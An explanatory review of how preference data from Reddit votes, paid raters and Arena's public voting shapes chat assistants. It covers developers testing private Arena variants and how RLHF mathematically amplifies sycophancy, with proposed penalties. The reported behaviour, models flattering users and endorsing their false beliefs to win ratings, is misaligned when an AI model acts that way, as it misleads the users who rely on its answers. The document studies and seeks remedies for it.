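Every subreddit uses the same upvote button, so differences in what subreddits upvote come mainly from members, moderators and local rules. A reward model trained on votes from many subreddits, without subreddit labels, learns a mixture of their preferences, weighted toward the largest communities. If an assistant tuned with this reward model became chattier, attributing the change to "Reddit's incentive" would be imprecise, because changing the mix of subreddits might affect the assistant more than changing how Reddit ranks or displays comments.

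### Are models tuned on votes different?

No published study appears to have labelled the same answers both by votes and by another method, then compared how the resulting models treat users. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the nearest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets and tested the results for ability and safety. One dataset was a sample from Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor to SHP that adds Stack Exchange. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better. The average also covers tests of reasoning and factual knowledge.

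| Preference data | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 (votes) | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange (votes) | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF (human choices) | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings of each aspect) | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

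Training on votes made the model more truthful on this test and worse at coding, but barely changed its safety. Training on UltraFeedback gave better results overall, although it has only about 61,000 examples and each vote dataset has 500,000. The results don't appear to show ragebait, but none of the tests measured jokes, flattery, overconfidence or hooks.

The datasets also contain different answers, so the labels may not have caused the differences in results. The coding loss, for example, probably came more from the forum text than from the votes. Direct preference optimisation, the method behind these figures, trains the model on the forum answers themselves. In a smaller run on Stack Exchange, Ivison and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, where the votes affect the model only through the reward model. The coding score was 46.4 with reinforcement learning and 42.4 with direct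 preference optimisation.

Cho and colleagues offer the only hint that training on upvotes makes a model more engaging. They found that a model tuned on SHP with one common method often gave answers that were less clear but more engaging, and they speculate, without measuring it, that Reddit's upvotes were the reason. In one of their samples, the model is asked to classify the sentiment of a tweet praising a cheat sheet, but it agrees with the tweet and then starts talking about jerks. This looks as much like a small model failing at the task as like an attempt to be engaging.

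Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could show a sample of SHP pairs, without their scores, to people who judge each answer on its own, then tune one model on those judgements and another on the votes. Any difference in how often the two models joke, hedge or tease when answering ordinary questions would have to come from the labels.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Vote datasets still circulate but seem to have become marginal in open work on tuning assistants. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists SHP among its human-labelled datasets, alongside others from 2025. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five widely used open datasets for preference tuning, and SHP isn't one of them. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, run their main experiments on HH-RLHF,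 UltraFeedback and TL;DR. TL;DR takes its posts from Reddit but its labels from paid raters. Movva and colleagues use SHP, but they study the dataset itself.

Kumar and colleagues had to use a copy of Reddit collected in April 2023 because the service that had provided public copies had stopped providing them. Open vote datasets therefore mostly reflect the tastes of Reddit users from several years ago. Companies that license Reddit's data haven't said whether they use it to build newer preference pairs.

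## Paid raters and public voting on model answers

Instead of using forum votes, developers can get direct comparisons by paying raters to judge pairs of answers from a model, or by using a website where the public votes on answers from competing models. The developer then gets these judgments through a labelling company or a voting site. These platforms set the rules for what earns money or rank, and those rules can affect which answers people choose.

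### What raters earn money for

AI companies often hire raters through outside firms. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites public reports of low pay, insecure contracts and high volumes of work in this industry. Most of the reports on psychological strain concern people who label harmful content, so it is unclear how far they apply to people who compare ordinary answers.

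Paying raters per task gives them a reason to hurry. A hypothetical rater paid 50 cents per comparison would make $15 an hour if she read both answers and chose in two minutes, but $3.75 an hour if she spent another six minutes checking a doubtful claim. She earns more by picking whichever answer looks right, probably the one that seems fluent, tidy and complete. Hurrying needn't make her favor the shorter answer, since she can skim.

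A time limit has a similar effect, but it also stops raters who would have checked the claim without extra pay. On many crowdwork sites, a client can also reject work and withhold payment. If the client rejects judgements that differ from the majority's, a rater earns more by guessing what the others will choose than by trusting her own reading, and she risks losing payment if she marks an answer down for an error the others missed. Written guidelines could help by telling raters to put accuracy first, but a long list of criteria may draw their attention to whatever is easiest to judge, such as a polite tone or a reply to every part of the question.

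All of these effects are plausible, but no published experiment appears to have measured them by having raters judge the same model answers under different pay rules or time limits. The nearest evidence comes from *Style Over Substance* (2025), in which Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had the judges rate qualities such as accuracy separately, which improved the language models' judgements but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers may have had no reason to spend time checking, or they may have been unable to find the errors even if they had checked. An experiment with planted errors and two pay schemes could distinguish these explanations.

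Even a few skewed judgements may bias a model. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models give higher scores to answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that a dataset with less than 1% biased examples was enough to create a significant bias.

### Strain shared by many raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress could change what a rater prefers, so that her choices reflect her working conditions as well as the answers. The stress might come from labelling violent material on other shifts, or from the preference work itself when users write about abuse or suicide.

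Suppose a fraction $f$ of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by $\delta$. If unstrained raters would choose it with probability $p_0$, the overall probability is

$$\bar{p}=p_0+f\delta$$

With $p_0=0.5$, $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, raters choose that kind of answer 53% of the time, and the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the other answer. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

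Developers often check quality by measuring how often raters agree, or how well a reward model predicts rater choices held back from training. Neither check detects a shift that all the raters share, because the raters still agree with one another and the held-back choices contain the same shift.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between judgements within a group is $\rho$, then $N$ raters provide about as much information as

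$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The correlation doesn't change the average shift $f\delta$, but it makes any estimate of the shift much less precise.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $f$, $\delta$ or $\rho$ for preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay advice. The effect should be strongest in conversations about distress or loneliness, whereas a general push for friendliness would show up in all conversations. Strain could also have the opposite effect, because an exhausted rater might just as easily lose patience with long, sympathetic answers. The most direct test is whether a rater's preference for validation grows with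 her exposure to distressing material, but only the companies have the records needed to check this. The framework also includes a pilot study that would run 200 prompts through three training stages of one open model. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether strain has any effect.

### How Arena ranks models

Public voting is easier to study because the largest site publishes some of its data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, as a developer does for a reward model, but it scores each model instead of each answer. On its chess-style scale, a 100-point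 lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote.

The site's design can affect votes too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat in May 2026. In these comparisons, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. The operators now estimate both effects and remove them from the scores. They also discard votes on over-repeated prompts (around 10% of the total), votes from conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its identity, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

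Developers compete for high ranks because they bring publicity and impress customers. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on the 20th, and a new Gemini regained first place on the 21st. Arena also shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models, which gives them data. Arena has a commercial interest too. LMArena began selling evaluations to AI companies in September 2025, and Arena (2026) announced in June that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million and that it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes a service, launched in July, that scores models using reward models built from the votes.

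### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, the operators, then called LMSYS, tried to separate the style of answers from their content. Their method, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference affects the vote. LMSYS calculates the length difference as $(L_A-L_B)/(L_A+L_B)$ and then standardizes it. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

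Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer in relative terms would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so lists owed much of their apparent appeal to appearing in longer answers.

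Correcting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first, so style didn't fully explain success. LMSYS also warned that longer answers may really be better, for instance because they include the reasoning. In that case, the correction removes credit the model deserves.

Tone also matters. In April 2025, the operators had a language model label the tone of chatbots' answers, as part of what Arena calls sentiment control. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. These win rates aren't adjusted for the models' strength, and newer, stronger models may also be more expressive. But when the operators added tone and emojis to the ranking formula, Grok-3 and an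 experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick still fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Correcting for style doesn't show whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a 25% weight, after search agents had checked over 2 million claims from real conversations. According to Arena, accuracy scores and vote scores were only weakly related, and most top models dropped as accuracy received more weight. A drop is expected, because when two measures are weakly related, the leaders on one usually do less well on the other. The result suggests that votes carry little information about accuracy, but it isn't evidence that voters prefer false answers.

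Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival public ranking that makes similar corrections, adjusting for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. An entry in Arena's changelog implies that by August 2025 its text ranking corrected for style by default. These corrections change the published scores but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on the voters' preference for length and cheerfulness.

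### Private testing of variants

A developer can also fit a model to Arena without training on any votes, by testing several versions and keeping the one that scores highest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

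The best of several scores is too high on average, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and random variation in the votes adds an error with standard deviation $s$. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's measured score will exceed the average variant's true score by about

$$c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where $c_N$ grows with the number of variants and is about 1.54 for ten. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. With ten variants, $\tau=20$ and $s=10$, the lead is about 34 points, of which 28 are real and 7 are luck, after rounding.

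Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several variants and choosing the best, but gave inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. Arena's operators replied that such numbers depend on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes raise a score by about 11 points, and that even this gain disappears as new votes arrive. They are right that new votes remove gains due to luck. They also say that any larger boost has to come from real improvements to the model, but an improvement here means whatever Arena's voters like better. If voters prefer chattier answers, new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the chattiest of ten variants.

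Singh and colleagues also ran tests on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The operators pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. Those for the different variants overlapped too. The tests show that small differences in score can easily change a model's rank, but they are weak evidence of how much a developer can gain by choosing among variants.

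The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues observed no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. The operators replied that their policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the present rules

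In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled people who had tried the released model. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, says that Meta may have submitted a different version, "optimized for conversationality". Arena's operators confirmed that the model was customised and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the released version to the site. On his blog, Willison (2025) also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

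The rules have since changed. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena marks scores from private testing as preliminary until it collects enough new votes after release. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for tests of public models, but the current rules no longer include this provision.

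Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones that score lower. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time. The current rules make it harder for developers to enter a special version that they never release to the public, but developers can still release whichever version Arena's voters liked best.

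### Absorption or competition for a prize

A lasting shift in a model's defaults counts as absorption even if the developer intended it, so tuning a model to win on Arena can be both absorption and open competition. Meta built the experimental Maverick to please voters, but by Zuckerberg's account the released model had none of that tuning, so its users would have been unaffected. If a developer releases the variant that won the most votes, everyone who uses the model gets the shifted defaults, even though the process looks like ordinary product testing.

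Some people see no harm in this. A textbook chapter from Manning attributes Llama 3's high Arena scores to its more fun personality and calls making models more fun "delivered value". Arena's operators say that communicating well is part of a good answer. This defence is reasonable for tone, if people still like a cheerful chatbot after weeks of use. It is weaker for length, because a long answer can seem thorough and win a vote even when it contains more errors.

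Training on Arena's data can fit a model to the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The models may also have learned which questions Arena's visitors ask rather than which style they reward.

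Developers' records would help settle what happens in practice. Researchers could use them to find out which variants a company tested and which one it would have released if it had ignored the Arena scores. They could then compare that variant with the released model on requests unlike those on Arena. If the released model were also wordier and more effusive on those requests, the ranking would have changed its default behavior.

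The style correction can also test whether developers were following the ranking, because it reduced the reward for long answers while people's liking for them presumably stayed the same. If developers were following it, those that test heavily on Arena should have shortened their models' answers more than those that rarely use it. A cleaner experiment would show voters the same answers with formatting and as plain text, then train one model on each set of votes. Any difference in how the two models wrote would come from how the answers were displayed.

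## How optimisation magnifies a bias in the ratings

Raters and voters often favour one kind of answer only slightly, but a model trained on their choices can give that kind of answer most of the time. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to affirm or flatter the user.

### Evidence that people favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the chance by more than about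 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

A newer audit by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. The researchers had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They did this for HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture the values of people in five countries. The margins in the table are the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

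| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters most favoured agreement when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. These figures don't control for other qualities, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were also clearer or more complete.

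In experiments, a chatbot's agreement also affected whether people wanted to keep using it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng et al. (2026) had participants discuss conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and more eager to use it again. More than 2,400 people took part, according to Stanford University (2026).

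These participants weren't voting on a public site, saw no running score and had no ranking to influence. The HH-RLHF raters were paid crowdworkers, and their overall preference for agreement was similar to that of Arena's unpaid visitors. People can therefore prefer agreement without a platform encouraging it, and a model trained on any of these people's choices could become sycophantic. But the differences between the datasets suggest that how a developer collects the choices can strengthen the preference or nearly remove it.

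People can also choose a sycophantic answer because it sounds convincing, even if they don't want to be flattered. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who believed one of them. One reply explained the mistake. The other agreed with it, and was chosen from 4,096 attempts to be as persuasive as possible. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else and couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Better-informed raters might be harder to mislead, but they wouldn't necessarily be less drawn to flattery.

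### How training reweights a model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight preference can become a strong habit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a known solution to the usual training objective, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training found the best possible model for that objective, the new probability of each answer would be

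$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the user's prompt, including any earlier conversation, and $y$ is a possible answer.
- $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that answer before reinforcement learning, and $\pi_\beta(y\mid x)$ is its probability afterwards.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer.
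- $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. It is 1 divided by the penalty weight, which the training formula in the background section also wrote as $\beta$. A penalty weight of 0.1 therefore means a pressure of 10, and here a high $\beta$ means strong optimisation.
- $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ over the starting model's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

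In this idealised picture, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that rises exponentially with the answer's reward. This makes some existing answers more common without adding new ones.

Now let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, the trait's frequency is the average of $g$. After training, it is the average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z_x(\beta)$. Subtracting the first from the second gives Shapira and colleagues' first theorem:

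$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The trait therefore becomes more common if and only if the starting model's answers with that trait get more weight, on average, than its answers without it.

When optimisation is weak, the condition is simpler. The change is then roughly $\beta$ times the covariance between the trait and the reward itself, and its direction depends on the mean reward gap:

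$$\Delta(x)=\text{average reward of agreeing answers}-\text{average reward of correcting answers}$$

For a prompt that contains a false belief, a little optimisation makes the model more likely to endorse the belief if $\Delta$ is positive and more likely to correct it if $\Delta$ is negative.

### A worked example

Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, whichever two answers they see. Sharma and colleagues found effects of about this size. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, for every such pair, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.20\beta}$.

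If a starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Although the raters were almost evenly split, training raises those odds to 0.52 at $\beta=1$, an agreement rate of 34%, and to 3.19 at $\beta=10$, a rate of 76%.

The table compares this model with one that almost never agreed to begin with.

| Agreement before training | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=30$ |
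|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 76% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 81% |

The second model barely changes at $\beta=1$. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change depends on the frequency of agreeing answers times the frequency of correcting ones, so a model that almost always corrects the user changes little. At high pressure, though, even the second model agrees most of the time, because training multiplies its odds of agreeing by the same factor as the first model's. These figures assume that training reaches the mathematical optimum, but real training runs usually stop short of it.

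A positive reward gap doesn't guarantee that agreement will grow at every pressure either. If all agreeing answers score 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining one scores 3, the average correction scores only 0.03, so weak optimisation favours agreement. Above a pressure of about 2.2, however, the rare excellent correction has so much weight that agreement drops below its starting rate. Shapira and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that strong optimisation depends more on the best answers in each group than on the average ones.

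Developers can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-$N$ selection, the model writes $N$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest reward. This makes a trait more common if it covaries positively with $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so the size of the increase depends on how much scores vary for other reasons.

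A slight bias matters less when raters care about many other things. In the first model above, if only agreement affected the score, a correction could score highest only when all $N$ answers were corrections. With four answers, the chance of that is $0.7^4$, or 24%, so agreement would again reach 76%. If scores within each group also varied along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gap of 0.20 would raise agreement from 30% to only about 34% with four answers and 39% with 32.

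### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The worked example assumed that raters were equally biased on every pair. Real raters vary, so Shapira and colleagues define a single number that summarises their choices on a prompt. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer $y_1$ agrees with the user's false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. If $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

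$$B(x)=\text{average over mixed pairs of}\;\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}$$

Pairs in which both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, are excluded because they carry no information about which group raters prefer. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters perfectly and there is unlimited data, $B$ equals the mean reward gap $\Delta$. A positive $B$ then produces a positive reward gap, which makes the model more sycophantic under weak optimisation.

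$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of all comparisons, but the lopsided losses in the tenth pair pull $B$ down to about −0.09, so correcting answers get the higher average reward. An audit that only counts how often agreement wins, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' table, can therefore predict the wrong direction.

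The formula never fits real people perfectly, and a poor fit can also reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least

$$\Delta(x)\;\ge\;B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $B=0.20$, $\delta=0.2$ and an average error of 2 percentage points, the gap must be at least 0.075. If the average error were 4 points, the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

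A positive $B$ is also different from a political slant. Raters may reward agreement with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next. Balancing the dataset between the two sides won't remove this bias, because the reward model can still learn to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this chain on three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They took their prompts from a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from trivia and other factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure. In others, the model has already answered, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

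For each prompt, the researchers used different instructions to get 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers from a model, then compared the average reward of each set. The correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on a substantial minority, roughly 30–40%, with similar rates for all three reward models. The agreeing answers came out ahead slightly more often on the "Are you sure?" prompts.

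The researchers next divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and used best-of-$N$ selection on answers from a different model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers, which makes the best-of-$N$ result less surprising. The result still shows that a tilt measured on scripted answers carries over to answers another model writes unprompted. The 30–40% estimate is less reliable. The researchers told the model to support the user when it wrote the agreeing answers, so those answers may have been more encouraging or assertive in style, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.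 At least one prompt, a question about the model's favourite colour that suggested blue, also contained no false belief.

The tests also did not involve changing the raters' choices to see whether the reward gap followed, so the link from biased ratings to a biased reward model rests on the mathematics and on correlations in existing data.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier obtained mixed results with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They tested, among other things, whether a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This kind of sycophancy decreased under best-of-$N$ selection with up to 32 answers, but increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The covariance theorem allows for both results, because whether optimisation increases or decreases sycophancy depends on what the starting model already writes and on which prompts it sees, and the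 two procedures differed in both respects.

Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contribute, so a model's sycophancy isn't proof that the ratings were biased.

### A penalty that cancels the growth

The theory suggests a remedy. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

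$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of its correcting answers. If the correcting answers already have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero. In the worked example the penalty is 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and agreement stays at 30% however hard the developer optimises.

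Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Training still rewards other things that raters like, such as clarity. But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that flattered people before this training will still flatter them as much afterwards.

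Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would more likely use one value of $\lambda$ for all prompts. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, but not necessarily on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

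Building the detector is harder, because it has to recognise that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, even if only by implication. Suppose the model in the worked example agrees 30% of the time, and the detector misses a fifth of those agreeing answers because they are subtle. At $\beta=10$, the penalty stops training from increasing the weight of obvious agreement, but training still multiplies the weight of subtle agreement by more than seven. Total agreement rises to about 50%, compared with 76% without the penalty, and almost two thirds of it is now the subtle kind that the detector misses.

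People may also prefer subtle agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which participants grew sceptical when a chatbot changed its opinion to match theirs and praised them heavily. When it changed its opinion without the praise, they noticed the change less and often found the chatbot more authentic. Penalising only heavy praise could therefore leave the more persuasive form of sycophancy in place.

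### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters might favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may find an agreeable answer kinder or more supportive, whatever they believe themselves. Or they may share the user's mistake and pick the answer that matches their own opinion. Shapira and colleagues argue that if shared mistakes matter much, ratings should be most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from people who didn't write the prompts, but they haven't tested this.

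The choice of raters alone could make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of people hold some false belief. Believers choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. Independent raters will then choose it $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 38\%$ of the time, which gives a reward gap of about −0.49. If believers rate the answers to their own prompts, they choose it 70% of the time and the gap is about +0.85. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at $\beta=1$ lowers that rate to 21% with independent raters and raises it to 50% with believers.

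Feedback inside a chatbot app nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings like those OpenAI used for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be a riskier source of reward than comparisons by strangers. But users have the advantage of sometimes knowing things about their own situation that a stranger can't check.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit gives weak evidence for the conjecture. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own requests, had by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also acted as users, and they preferred agreement on contested factual claims slightly more than Arena's visitors did (9.8 points against 7.8). The datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

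Stack Exchange might offer a cleaner comparison, because askers choose the accepted answer while most upvotes come from other people. Researchers could find questions that contain a mistaken assumption and check whether askers accept answers that repeat it more often than other readers upvote them. They could also test this directly by recording people's beliefs about the topics of their own prompts and a stranger's, then having them rate answers to both.

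### Other engaging traits

The covariance theorem holds for any trait that an observer can score within fixed limits, including jokes, length, bold text and cliffhangers. But for each trait, researchers have to show that the reward favours it and that the starting model sometimes produces it. If strain biased raters' choices as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, the illustrative reward gap of 0.12 used earlier would raise a trait's share of answers from 30% to 59% at $\beta=10$.

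A trait can also spread without anyone preferring it if it tends to appear alongside something raters like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this with AI judges instead of people. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

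The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 10 training steps, models rewarded for the values endorsed users' unwarranted claims 0.34 percentage points more often than models rewarded for the opposites. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The theory predicts this steady growth as optimisation increases. However, the effect was modest, and 20 random values produced differences in both directions.

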